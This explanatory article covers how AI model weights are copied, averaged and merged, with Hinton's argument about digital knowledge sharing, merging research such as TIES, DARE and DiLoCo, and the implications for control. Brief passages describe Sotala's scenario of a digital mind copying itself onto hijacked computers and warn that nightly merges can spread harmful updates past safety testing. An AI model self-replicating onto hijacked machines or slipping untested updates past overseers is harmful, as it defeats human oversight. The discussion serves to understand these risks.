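# How cheap copying and merging of model weights changes the alignment and control of AI

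## What does it mean to copy, average and merge model weights?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers in this chain that training adjusts are called weights. A trained model consists of its weights and its architecture, the plan that fixes which number multiplies what. The weights fit in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and anyone who has two such files for the same architecture can average them number by number, neither of which is possible with brains. Averaging produces a third file, which is sometimes a working model with part of what each of the other two had learned, and sometimes useless.

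Copying and averaging weights matter for both alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and control, which means keeping them in check if they do not. The weights hold everything that training has put into a model, including its skills and its tendencies to help, refuse or deceive, so copying spreads all of these and averaging mixes them.

### Weights, steps and updates

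Each weight is the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, explained how training sets these strengths in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a network has to tell pictures of birds from other pictures. Its weights start out random, so it might give a picture of a bird a 50 per cent chance of showing a bird. One could change a single weight slightly, run a few hundred pictures through the network, keep the change if the answers improved, and go on to the next weight. This would eventually work, but Hinton thinks it would take billions of years.

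Backpropagation does the job for all the weights at once. It takes the gap between the network's answer and the right one, sends it backward through the connections, and computes for every weight which way a small change would move the error. This list, one number per weight, is the gradient. Training then takes a step against it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Each training step is tiny. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 55 per cent, a step aims to raise it to 55.001 per cent. A language model learns in the same way, except that the right answer is the next word of some text, so nobody has to label the examples. According to Hinton, the largest models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples.

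Once training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and loads them onto many machines. Each running process that uses the weights is an instance. A thousand instances can hold separate conversations, but these don't change the weights, and anything an instance works out is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it as text. Continual learning is learning that happens during use and lasts beyond a single session. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told a conference in September 2025 that getting the full power of experience will take continual learning, "which we don't yet have" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025).

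A copy is a duplicate of a model's weights that a developer can keep training separately from the original. The copy's update is its weights after that training minus its weights before, which researchers who study merging call a task vector. For example, suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model. Copy A trains on contracts and ends at 0.56, an update of +0.06. Copy B trains on chemistry and ends at 0.48, an update of −0.02. Averaging the two copies halves both updates, so A's adds 0.03 to the original value and B's subtracts 0.01, which gives 0.52. Adding both updates in full would give 0.54 instead.

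Merging means combining the weights of several trained copies by arithmetic, without retraining, and averaging is its simplest form. Researchers call it interference when the updates conflict and the merged model loses ability. Nobody can tell by looking at a trillion averaged weights whether the model is competent at law, at chemistry or at neither. That depends on conditions such as whether the copies were trained from the same original model.

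### Four ways for copies to share what they learn

The tightest way to combine copies is to share gradients during training. Each copy computes a gradient on a different batch of data, the copies average these gradients, and all of them take the same step, so their weights stay identical. Because the average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average error, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as training a single model on all the batches together. Developers use this method to spread large training runs over thousands of chips. The word "copies" is slightly misleading here, because the chips are sharing the work of training one set of weights.

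Copies can also train separately for thousands of steps each and average their weights only afterwards. If every copy took one plain gradient step from the common ancestor, this would give the same result as sharing gradients. After thousands of steps the results differ, because each copy computes its later gradients at a point no other copy has reached. No theorem guarantees that the midpoint between two good models is also good. However, this method needs far less communication between machines.

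A developer can pool the copies' logs instead of merging their weights. Each copy records what it tried and what happened, and the developer trains one model on all the logs and sends the new weights to every machine. Because the experience is transferred as data, the models don't need a common ancestor or even the same architecture. When one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs, the method is called distillation. Training on logs requires another round of training, and anything the logs leave out is lost.

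Text notes are the least resource-intensive way for instances to share what they have learned. For example, an instance that finds that a database rejects dates in the American format can write this down for other instances to read when they start work. No weights change. The note helps only while it is part of the text an instance is processing, where it takes up room, and it suits a fact about dates better than a feel for good prose. But a person can read a note, and can't learn the same thing by reading a trillion slightly altered weights.

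Pooling here means any method that puts what many instances experienced into the weights of one shared model. This can be done by combining the instances' gradients, averaging their weights, or training the model on their logs. Sharing notes between instances is not pooling, because the content of the notes never enters the weights.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton bases an argument about the future of intelligence on the ability of digital networks to share what they learn through gradients and weights. In a July 2025 stage interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that people can make many identical copies of a network, train each on different data, and average their gradients or weights so that every copy benefits from what the others saw. Human brains are analogue and all slightly different, so one person's connection strengths would be useless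 to another, and people have to put what they know into sentences. In a June 2026 podcast, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he described each copy computing a change to the weights and all of them adopting the average change. In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University, summarised by the site Stellar Moments, he compared the copies to a thousand students who each take one of a thousand courses and keep sharing weights, so that after a few years they all know the content of every course.

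*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture by Hinton, distinguishes immortal from mortal computation. Digital computation is immortal because it keeps software separate from hardware, so a model can run on any suitable machine and survives as long as someone has stored its weights. This separation requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. The alternative is to give it up and build low-power analogue hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. This computation is mortal because what one device learns is useless in any other and is lost when that device stops working. The only way to pass the knowledge on is distillation, in which a newer device learns to imitate the older one's outputs, and Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

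So the advantage comes from digital hardware, not from artificial intelligence itself, and a future industry that switched to analogue chips to save power might lose it, though it is unclear how completely. In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous forum writer the gears to ascension (2023) accepted that an exact replica of such a chip would not behave exactly like the original, but expected that scanning the chip and then distilling from it would get close enough.

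Hinton argued from this in July 2025 that digital systems "might just be a better form of intelligence", in which case they may not need people. His evidence for the sharing is that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. This is good evidence for sharing gradients during training, which is how those chatbots were trained on so much text, but much weaker evidence for averaging the weights of copies that have trained separately for months. Hinton mentions the two methods together, but they are equivalent only when the copies synchronize after every training step.

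### How many bits?

Hinton usually compares a sentence, which carries about 100 bits, with an exchange between networks of a trillion weights, which carries trillions of bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) The ratio is at least ten billion. He has given other ratios elsewhere. The abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information. The Queen's lecture puts the factor in the billions, and a lecture in Hobart, also summarised by Stellar Moments, compares a billion bits with a hundred, a factor of ten million. The ratios differ mostly because he has networks of different sizes in mind. At one bit per weight, a billion weights give the Hobart ratio of ten million, and a trillion weights give ten billion.

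The figure of 100 bits per sentence is roughly right. Alexiglad's blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits per second, and Digital Watch measured Hinton's speech at 175 words a minute. Together these give 13 to 21 bits a word, so 100 bits is a sentence of five to eight words. Hinton's own sentences are longer, but the order of magnitude is right. By comparison, a trillion weights stored at one byte (eight bits) each come to eight trillion bits, and a person talking without pause at the same rates would need 4,000 to 6,500 years to convey that much.

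These numbers measure the channel, though, and not what comes through it. A file of N weights at b bits each can carry at most N × b bits. What it does carry depends on what the copy has seen. Suppose that a copy reads one new sentence of 100 bits and takes a single training step. Backpropagation nudges practically all of its trillion weights, and the update takes up eight trillion bits on the wire. Yet any machine that had the common ancestor, the training code and the sentence could have computed the very same update for itself. The other copies therefore receive at most 100 bits that they did not already have. Leaving aside random choices made during training, the rule is:

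information gained ≤ the smaller of (information in the new data) and (N × b)

The gain can be much smaller than even this. If a thousand copies study the same textbook, their thousand updates together carry only about one textbook's worth of information. Averaging loses more, because the individual updates can't be recovered from their mean. Some of what remains will be noise, or mistakes that one copy made and the rest now share.

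The bit counts of a sentence and a weight file also aren't quite comparable. A sentence can be short because it relies on what the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" takes only a few dozen bits and can change a driver's whole route. The file's count includes every digit of every weight, whether or not that digit matters.

Hinton's point still holds, but more narrowly. When copies have each processed trillions of words, the limit set by the data is no longer tight. He told Mounk that large models have to squeeze trillions of bits of knowledge into only a trillion connections, and nobody could pass on that much by talking. But when an instance has spent an afternoon learning how one company files its invoices, a page of notes might pass on what it learned nearly as well as a trillion weights.

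### What copying costs, and what it leaves to pay

Copying a model with a trillion weights takes minutes inside a data centre. At one byte per weight, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 100-gigabit link, which is ordinary inside a data centre, moves 100 billion bits a second, so the copy takes 80 seconds. At two bytes per weight, it takes 160 seconds. Real links run somewhat below their rated speed, so actual copies take somewhat longer.

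Training is expensive because it uses each weight far more often than copying does. To copy a model, a computer reads each weight once. To train a network in which every weight takes part in every example, the computer has to use each weight at least once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, for each of trillions of examples. A developer trains the model once and can then make as many copies as it likes, each in 80 seconds.

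Copying weights does not reduce the hardware needed to run them. Each loaded copy needs a terabyte of fast memory, or ten chips that hold 100 gigabytes each, so a thousand separately loaded copies need ten thousand chips. Instances with identical weights can share one loaded file and answer many users from it. Once copies have been trained separately, their weights differ and each needs its own loaded file, which gives an operator an economic reason to merge them back into one.

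Because each transfer takes 80 seconds, it matters how often copies exchange what they learn. If they shared gradients over such a link at every step, sending alone would take 8 million seconds, about three months, in a run of 100,000 steps. Developers avoid this with much faster connections between neighbouring chips. Copies that average their weights once a night can be on different continents, since the transfer barely slows them down.

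### An older idea, and what hangs on it

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveyed what a mind running on a computer, whether an artificial intelligence or a simulated human brain, could do that a human cannot. Raising a child takes about two decades and, in the United States, well over $200,000. Copying a digital mind, Sotala wrote, costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it, so the available hardware determines how many copies there can be. On cautious assumptions about computer viruses and future home computers, he estimated that a single mind running on hijacked computers could make 12,000 copies of itself. He also expected that a mind that had mastered a skill could pass it to all the others, "to the extent that skills can be modularized", and that copies with the same goal system could co-operate perfectly because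 they would not need to guard against defectors.

Sotala had no experiments to go on, but researchers can now test his conditions, at least on small models. The answers matter partly because they affect how fast AI could improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that if thousands of instances could pool what each of them learns on the job, AI might improve much faster than it does when a model learns only in its developer's training runs.

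Another question is whether the copies keep the same values, meaning the stable tendencies that determine what a model aims at and what it refuses. Identical files have identical values at first. Sotala's perfectly co-operating copies would have to keep those values through a year of training on different work, and then after their weights are averaged with those of the other copies, which will also have changed.

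Last, merging makes oversight harder, because a safety test examines one set of weights. If an operator merges its copies every night, nobody has tested the model it runs the next morning. A harmful update can also reach the next machine within the same 80 seconds.

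## When does averaging separately trained copies work?

Averaging the weights of two trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly, even when the two do exactly the same thing. The main exception is networks that started from the same weights and have not moved too far from them. Most copies a developer would want to merge are of this kind.

### Why averaging should fail

Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, which are artificial neurons between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and passes the result on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on 0. (Engineers call this rule ReLU.) The first unit has an input weight of +1 and the second has −1. Both have an output weight of +1, so the network computes the absolute value of x:

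output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

If x is 3, the units pass on 3 and 0, and if x is −3, they pass on 0 and 3, so the output is 3 either way.

If the two units are swapped, the input weights become −1 and +1. The network still computes |x|, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

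The damage builds up gradually between the two. A mixture of three quarters original and one quarter swapped has input weights of +0.5 and −0.5 and computes half of |x|. Researchers track this with the loss, a number for how wrong a network's answers are. They move in a straight line from the weights of network A to those of network B, measure the loss along the way, and compute

barrier = highest loss on the line − mean loss of A and B

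If the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. Every network on the line between them then has low loss, including the midpoint, which is their average. In the |x| example, both original networks have zero loss, so the barrier equals the loss of the useless network at the midpoint.

Units can be mismatched in far more ways in large networks, because a layer of n units has n! possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings of a network with three layers of 512 units at 10^3498. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights settle on the same one. Unit 17 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other, and the averaged unit would then respond properly to neither.

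### What a common ancestor changes

Copies of a trained network start with their units in the same order, but a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that averaging will work. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of each of several image classifiers on the same images in different random orders, then measured the error of weighted averages of the two. When they split the copies before any training, while the weights were still random, the averages did no better than guessing, except for the smallest network, which read handwritten digits.

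They then trained a single network for a while before splitting it, and the barrier disappeared. They counted two copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 3 per cent of its training before the split, while ResNet-50, a larger one trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, needed 20 per cent. A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. So they repeated the test on two of the networks, giving the copies a full training run after the split, and the barriers were the same as in the shorter runs.

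The copies therefore need to share some training, not just the same random starting weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that early training gives each unit a particular role, which later training mostly preserves. In a random network, units have no roles yet, so small chance differences in the order of the data can decide which unit takes which role.

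Language models are well past this stage when developers copy them. A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found that networks trained from the same pretrained weights stay in the same low-loss region, or basin, and remain close to each other.

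Closeness matters because it limits how much harm averaging can do. Song and Zheng give a standard bound:

loss of the average − mean loss of the two copies ≤ (c ÷ 8) × (distance between the copies)²

Here c is the sharpest curvature of the loss, and the distance is the straight-line distance over all the weights together. Doubling the distance between the copies quadruples the upper limit on the damage, but distant copies can still average well if the loss between them is flat.

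### Lining up unrelated networks

If the order of the units were the only obstacle to averaging, reordering one network's units to match the other's would remove it. In the |x| example, swapping the units back makes the average perfect. Ainsworth and colleagues applied this idea to real networks. Their fastest method works on one layer at a time. It compares the weights going into and out of every unit in both networks and finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the greatest overall similarity. It keeps revisiting the layers until no pairing changes. This usually takes seconds and requires no training data.

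Reordering removed the loss barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits, and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It lowered the barrier by 67 per cent on ImageNet and failed on narrow networks. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, so the method relies on ordinary training tending to find compatible solutions. They also merged two networks trained on differently skewed halves of a dataset. The merged network had a lower loss than either of them but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data.

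Averaging gets harder with more networks. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, averaged five independently trained ResNets and got 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Aligning all five to a common order raised this to 40 per cent. A further correction called REPAIR, which restores the normal mean and spread of the signals inside the merged network, raised it to 69 per cent. A single ResNet-20 gets about 92 per cent.

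Two transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, can also differ in ways that reordering can't fix. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and one can rotate the axes of this list as well as reorder them, provided that the surrounding weights rotate to compensate. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained an alignment that allows such rotations. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 with plain averaging, 0.45 with reordering alone and zero with rotations. For two six-layer GPT-2-style language models, the corresponding figures were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

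These last figures can be converted to probabilities, because a language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next word. At a barrier of 4.35, the worst mixture typically assigns the correct word about one seventy-seventh of the probability that the original models did. At 0.41 it assigns about two thirds, which is much better but still noticeably worse than the originals. Finding the alignment also required training for a quarter of a pass through the data, compared with five passes for each model.

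Later work has widened the range of architectures more than the size of the models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends unit matching to models in which only some parts of the network process each input. It also cites earlier results on ResNets in which matching worked better as networks got wider but worse as they got deeper. The experiments in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) include image transformers and a 12-layer GPT-2 model. All of these networks are far smaller than current language models, and most of the tests combined two networks that had learned the same task from the same data, which is easier than combining the different skills of two unrelated models.

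### Adding up updates

With a common ancestor, none of this alignment is necessary, and the question becomes how to combine the copies' updates. Most methods are variations on one formula:

merged = ancestor + λ × (sum of updates)

The number λ (lambda) sets how far to move from the ancestor. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor and three copies change it by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.05. These changes sum to +0.04, so the merged weight is 0.54 with λ = 1, 0.52 with λ = 0.5, and about 0.513 with λ = 1/3, which is the plain average of the three copies.

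Plain averaging became popular in 2022 through "model soups". Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one model several times on the same task with different settings, then averaged the resulting versions. Developers would normally keep only the best version, but the average was often better. A variant, the greedy soup, adds the versions one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the average's score on held-out data. Averaging works well here because all the copies are trained on the same task, so the differences between them are largely noise. If eight copies are each trained on a different task, averaging them cuts each copy's update to an eighth of its size.

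**Task arithmetic** counters this dilution with an adjustable λ. The developer adds up the copies' updates, tries several values of λ to scale the sum, and keeps the value that does best on held-out data. A larger λ restores the strength of each skill but also magnifies every conflict, because it scales the changes to all weights equally. The developer can also subtract an update to weaken a behaviour.

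**TIES** tries to remove two kinds of interference: small changes that are mostly noise, and changes that push the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe its three steps:

1. Trim each update by setting its smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and see whether the total is positive or negative.
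3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignore the others, multiply by λ and add the result to the ancestor.

The table shows the results of applying three methods to the weight above and to a second weight that changed substantially only in copy A. The trimming step removes changes smaller than 0.01.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's update | +0.060 | +0.090 |
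| Copy B's update | +0.030 | +0.004 |
| Copy C's update | −0.050 | −0.002 |
| Change after plain averaging | +0.013 | +0.031 |
| Change after task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | +0.020 | +0.046 |
| Change after TIES, λ = 1 | +0.045 | +0.090 |

TIES keeps all of copy A's change to the second weight, whereas averaging keeps only a third of it. But TIES discards copy C's change to the first weight, and if that weight was important to what C had learned, the merged model loses some of C's skill.

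**DARE** reduces collisions by randomly dropping a fraction p of the changes in each update, often 90 per cent or more, and dividing the rest by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, a change of +0.06 becomes either 0 or +0.6, which still averages out to +0.06. The chance that two copies both change a given weight falls from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent. The developer then combines the thinned updates by task arithmetic or TIES. The random errors largely cancel because a layer adds up thousands of small contributions, but this depends on the changes being small. According to Crisostomi, DARE can collapse even at moderate dropping rates if the copies have gone through training closer to a second pretraining.

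**Iso-C** is one of a newer group of spectral methods, which treat a layer's weights as a whole matrix instead of one by one. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength. Iso-C adds up the copies' updates for a layer, splits the sum into these directions, replaces every strength with the average (9, 2 and 1 would become 4, 4 and 4) and puts the matrix back together. It targets interference in which a few strong directions overwhelm skills stored in weak ones. A related method, TSV-Merge, keeps only the strongest directions of each copy's update, then adjusts them so that they don't overlap with those of other copies.

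### How far copies can drift

Merging exactly matches training with shared gradients when each copy has taken only one plain gradient step. Crisostomi proves that the match gets worse with more steps, by an amount that depends on the step size and the curvature of the loss. This suggests merging early, before the copies have finished learning.

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, for anywhere from 2 to 2,048 steps, and merged the eight copies. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the copies improved from 88.4 to 90.0 per cent, but the merged models got worse by about 3 points with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and by about 1 point with the spectral methods. Results were similar for T5, a small language model, on seven tasks. The copies gained 3.7 points, while the merged models lost between 2.4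 and 4.6 points with every method except plain averaging, which held steady but scored worse than the others overall. The cause seems to be that late in training a copy mostly memorizes a few difficult examples, and merging destroys this knowledge first.

However, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found nearly the reverse. They fine-tuned newer language models, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 to 4 billion weights, on subjects such as mathematics and code. They trained some copies for up to five times as long as was best for the copy itself. Plain averaging of these overtrained copies lost 14 to 23 points, but TIES did best with them, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with copies stopped at their own optimum. The barrier between copies grew with training but stayed below 0.35.

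Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA kept the copies' weights close enough to average. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which limits the directions in which a copy can move. This can't be the whole explanation, because Horoi and colleagues found that long training did even more harm to LoRA copies than to fully fine-tuned ones. Kozodoi and colleagues used a larger add-on and larger models, and either might account for the difference. For now there is no general rule for how many training steps are too many, so a developer would have to test its own model and merging method.

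How well copies merge depends on what they learn as well as how long they train. According to *Will it Merge?* (2026), an update is more likely to merge well if the ancestor already did well on the new training data. This is a problem for developers who want to pool what copies learn, because the most valuable experience is often the least familiar. Developers can keep copies closer to the ancestor, but so far this has helped only a little. In an experiment on image models in *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), penalizing large training steps raised the merged models' normalized accuracy by an average of 0.41.

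### Larger and better ancestors

Most early experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion weights and merged two or three copies. In 2024 Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merges with Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes, from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies on eight kinds of task, such as summarizing and answering questions, and merged between two and eight at a time. They scored each merged model against the specialist copies. A score of 1 means the merged model did as well on each task as the copy trained for that task.

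The quality of the ancestor made a large difference. With the plain pretrained model at 8 billion weights, the score fell from 0.66 for two merged copies to 0.39 for eight. With an ancestor that had first been trained to follow instructions in general, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models also merged better, with few exceptions, and more of their copies could be merged successfully. At 64 billion weights, with the better ancestor, plain averaging did about as well as TIES and DARE. The study suggests this is because a very large model has so many spare weights that its copies seldom interfere with each other.

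Some merges of more than six copies of the larger instruction-trained models did better on unfamiliar tasks than a single model trained on all eight kinds of data. This is encouraging for pooling, but the copies had all learned clean, separate tasks in one laboratory under one training recipe.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging under less tidy conditions in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They downloaded 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Different people had made these versions for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. They merged random selections of them and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably helped, and with all 12 copies it beat the original model by an average of 1.0 point. TIES gained 0.1 points. TSV-Merge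 lost 2.4 and Iso-C lost 5.4, and both did worse as the number of copies grew.

Iso-C failed here even though it had been among the best methods in Horoi and colleagues' image experiments. Hitit and colleagues found that the two spectral methods moved the merged model much further from the ancestor than the other methods did, probably out of the basin. Raising weak directions to average strength makes sense when each holds part of a distinct skill, but it amplifies noise if many of them are just left over from twelve unrelated projects.

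The one-point gain can't be compared directly with the 0.86 score because the two studies measured different things. Yadav and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's skill survived merging, while Hitit and colleagues tested whether the merged model was better in general than its ancestor. Most of the downloaded copies were not, and a copy picked at random was 1.1 points worse, but merging them produced a model slightly better than the ancestor. For three of the four ancestors, merging four or more copies also gave, on average, a better model than the best single copy.

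### Within a lineage, but not across lineages

The evidence suggests that merging works within a lineage, meaning a trained model and the copies descended from it. A company that runs many copies of its own model is well placed to merge them because it controls the ancestor, the training recipe and how long the copies learn apart. It can also use each merged model as the ancestor for the next round, so that the copies start every round identical. Frequent merging should therefore be more likely to work than letting copies learn separately for a year before merging them.

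Two companies that each trained a large model from scratch can't combine them by averaging their weights. The architectures usually differ, so most weights in one model have no counterpart in the other. Even if the architectures were identical, plain averaging would very likely produce nonsense, and matching up the two networks' weights first has worked only on small networks. The companies would have to pool what their models learned through logs or distillation. Averaging can also spread a harmful update among relatives of the model in which it arose, but the update would need another route into an unrelated model.

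## How much do copies gain by averaging what they learned?

Averaging the weights of copies of the same ancestor usually gives a working model, but each extra copy adds less than the one before. Researchers have measured this both when they merge the copies once after training and when they average them thousands of times during training. A few copies bring most of the gain. Splitting a fixed amount of training among many copies usually makes the resulting model worse.

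### Merging once

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built 10,866 merged models to measure how the loss depends on the number of copies merged. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At each size they trained nine copies of one ancestor, one each on physics, chemistry, biology, computer code and five branches of mathematics. They merged the copies in every possible combination, or in a sample of combinations for the larger models, using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. They measured each merged model's loss on new text from these subjects.

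One formula fits the results for all four methods:

expected loss = L∞ + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of merged copies, and L∞ is the floor, the loss that merged models would approach as k grew. The other term is the part of the loss that more copies can remove, and b is a small correction (for plain averaging, between 0 and 0.43 depending on the subject). The loss is "expected" because it is an average over all possible sets of k copies, some of which combine better than others.

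With b = 0, the shrinking term is A for one copy, A/5 for five and A/10 for ten. Five copies therefore remove 80 per cent of it, ten remove 90 per cent, and a thousand would remove 99.9 per cent. The measurements show nearly the same pattern. Merging five copies typically gave 85 per cent of the improvement seen between one copy and nine, and merging six gave 90 per cent. The curve is so regular that Wang and colleagues could predict the whole of it from the losses with one, two and four copies.

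### Why each extra copy matters less

The 1/k term appears because averaging k independent copies leaves the mean update unchanged but divides the variance (the mean squared deviation) by k. Suppose training changes one weight by +0.06 in half of all copies and by −0.02 in the other half. The mean update is +0.02, and every copy deviates from it by 0.04, so the variance is 0.0016. If a developer averages several copies chosen at random, the deviations partly cancel and the result tends to land closer to +0.02.

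To see what this does to the loss, take the point that the mean update leads to and move a small distance d away from it. The loss there is approximately

loss at the mean update + slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

Now average this over all the choices of copies. The slope term disappears, because d is positive as often as it is negative. The squared term doesn't, because d² is never negative, and its average is the variance divided by k. This gives

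expected loss = loss at the mean update + ½ × curvature × variance ÷ k

If the curvature in the example is 10, the expected loss is 0.008 above the floor for a single copy and 0.002 above it for an average of four copies.

Wang and colleagues prove the same result for a whole network, where the constant in the shrinking term is

A = ½c²Tr(HΣ)

Σ is a table of how much the copies' updates vary, and H is a table of how sharply the loss curves. Tr(HΣ) multiplies the variation by the curvature in each direction and adds up the products. Disagreement among the copies therefore raises the loss most in directions where the loss curves sharply, and has little effect where it is flat. The developer applies the averaged update at strength c, which is 1 for plain averaging. L∞ is the loss after applying only the mean update at this strength. It equals the ancestor's loss, minus the improvement from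 the copies' common direction of learning, plus a penalty if the update overshoots.

The proof assumes that the copies are independent draws from one population and have equal weight, and that c stays the same as their number grows. If a developer adds the full updates together instead of averaging them, c equals k, and the same calculation gives a term that grows in proportion to k. This is one reason task arithmetic needs a smaller λ with more copies.

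The derivation also limits what we can infer from the law about pooling knowledge. Averaging keeps what the copies' updates have in common and shrinks whatever is peculiar to one of them. This helps if the peculiarities are noise, but it also dilutes a skill that only one copy learned. The floor is therefore the loss of a model that has received the average of the updates from all nine subjects, not the loss of a model that has mastered them all.

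In this experiment, the merged models performed almost as well as a model trained on all the subjects together. However, the subjects were closely related. All the copies also learned from worked solutions written by a single model, DeepSeek-R1, so they probably had much in common that averaging would preserve.

### More copies or a bigger model?

Merging nine copies instead of using one reduced the average loss by 0.077 at 0.5 billion weights (from 0.816 to 0.739) and by 0.063 at 32 billion (from 0.493 to 0.430). With nine copies merged at each size, moving from the small ancestor to the large one reduced the loss by 0.309. According to the fitted curve, plain averaging at 32 billion weights can't reduce the loss below about 0.42, so adding more copies, however many, would gain only about 0.01. This is an extrapolation, because the main experiment had only nine copies to merge, but a smaller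 test with 16 subjects followed the same curve.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, because both the floor and the shrinking term fall as models grow. Their fits for plain averaging support the fall in the floor much better than the fall in the shrinking term. In seven of the nine subjects, A hardly changes with model size. A bigger ancestor helps mostly because it starts out as a better model.

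Merging more copies also makes the result more predictable. When models with 32 billion weights were merged using DARE, the gap between the best and worst choice of copies fell from about 0.086 with one copy to 0.015 with eight. The choice of method also matters less as copies are added, and by about eight copies, all four methods were within roughly 2 per cent of each other.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, though. As more copies were merged, the benchmark scores of two Llama models rose quickly up to about three copies and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues do not claim that benchmark scores follow their formula.

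### Averaging during training

Copies can merge repeatedly during training. By 1993, researchers had studied methods that alternate separate training with averaging, and in 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced a version called federated averaging. They designed it for data spread over many people's devices, which a company can't collect because of privacy or limited bandwidth. A server sends its current weights to the devices, and each device takes several training steps on its own data. The devices send back their updated weights without the data, and the server adopts a weighted average of those weights before repeating the cycle.

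Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this to language models. Their aim was to train one model in several data centres with slow connections between them. Each group of well-connected chips forms a worker, which holds one copy of the model. A round of DiLoCo has four steps:

1. Every worker starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own portion of the data, typically for between 30 and 500 steps.
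3. The workers compute their updates, send them to each other and average them.
4. An "outer" optimizer uses the average update to change the shared weights, and the next round begins.

The outer optimizer adds momentum to the average. Momentum is a running total of the updates from earlier rounds, so the weights move further in directions that recur.

Long waits between rounds do little harm. In one test, Douillard and colleagues lengthened the wait from 50 steps to 1,000. The workers exchanged updates 20 times less often, and the model's perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick the next piece of text from 15 equally likely options.)

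In July 2026, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, pointed out that DiLoCo is very close to merging. Without momentum, the fourth step becomes

new weights = old weights + η × (mean of the updates)

where η is a step size. This is the same as the formula for task arithmetic, with the old shared weights as the ancestor and λ equal to η divided by the number of workers. So plain DiLoCo is repeated merging, in which each merged model becomes the ancestor of the next round. An operator that merged its copies every night would be doing much the same thing, though over longer periods and with more varied work.

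### What it costs to split the work

Horoi and colleagues trained a language model with 178 million weights using between 1 and 128 workers. Every 30 steps, the workers averaged what they had learned. The table gives the final loss. Ordinary data-parallel training, in which the chips share gradients at every step, reached a loss of 2.881.

| Workers | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated merging, no momentum | 2.887 | 2.990 | 3.178 | 3.601 |
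| DiLoCo | 2.869 | 2.950 | 3.077 | 3.355 |
| IsoLoCo | 2.842 | 2.889 | 2.992 | 3.160 |

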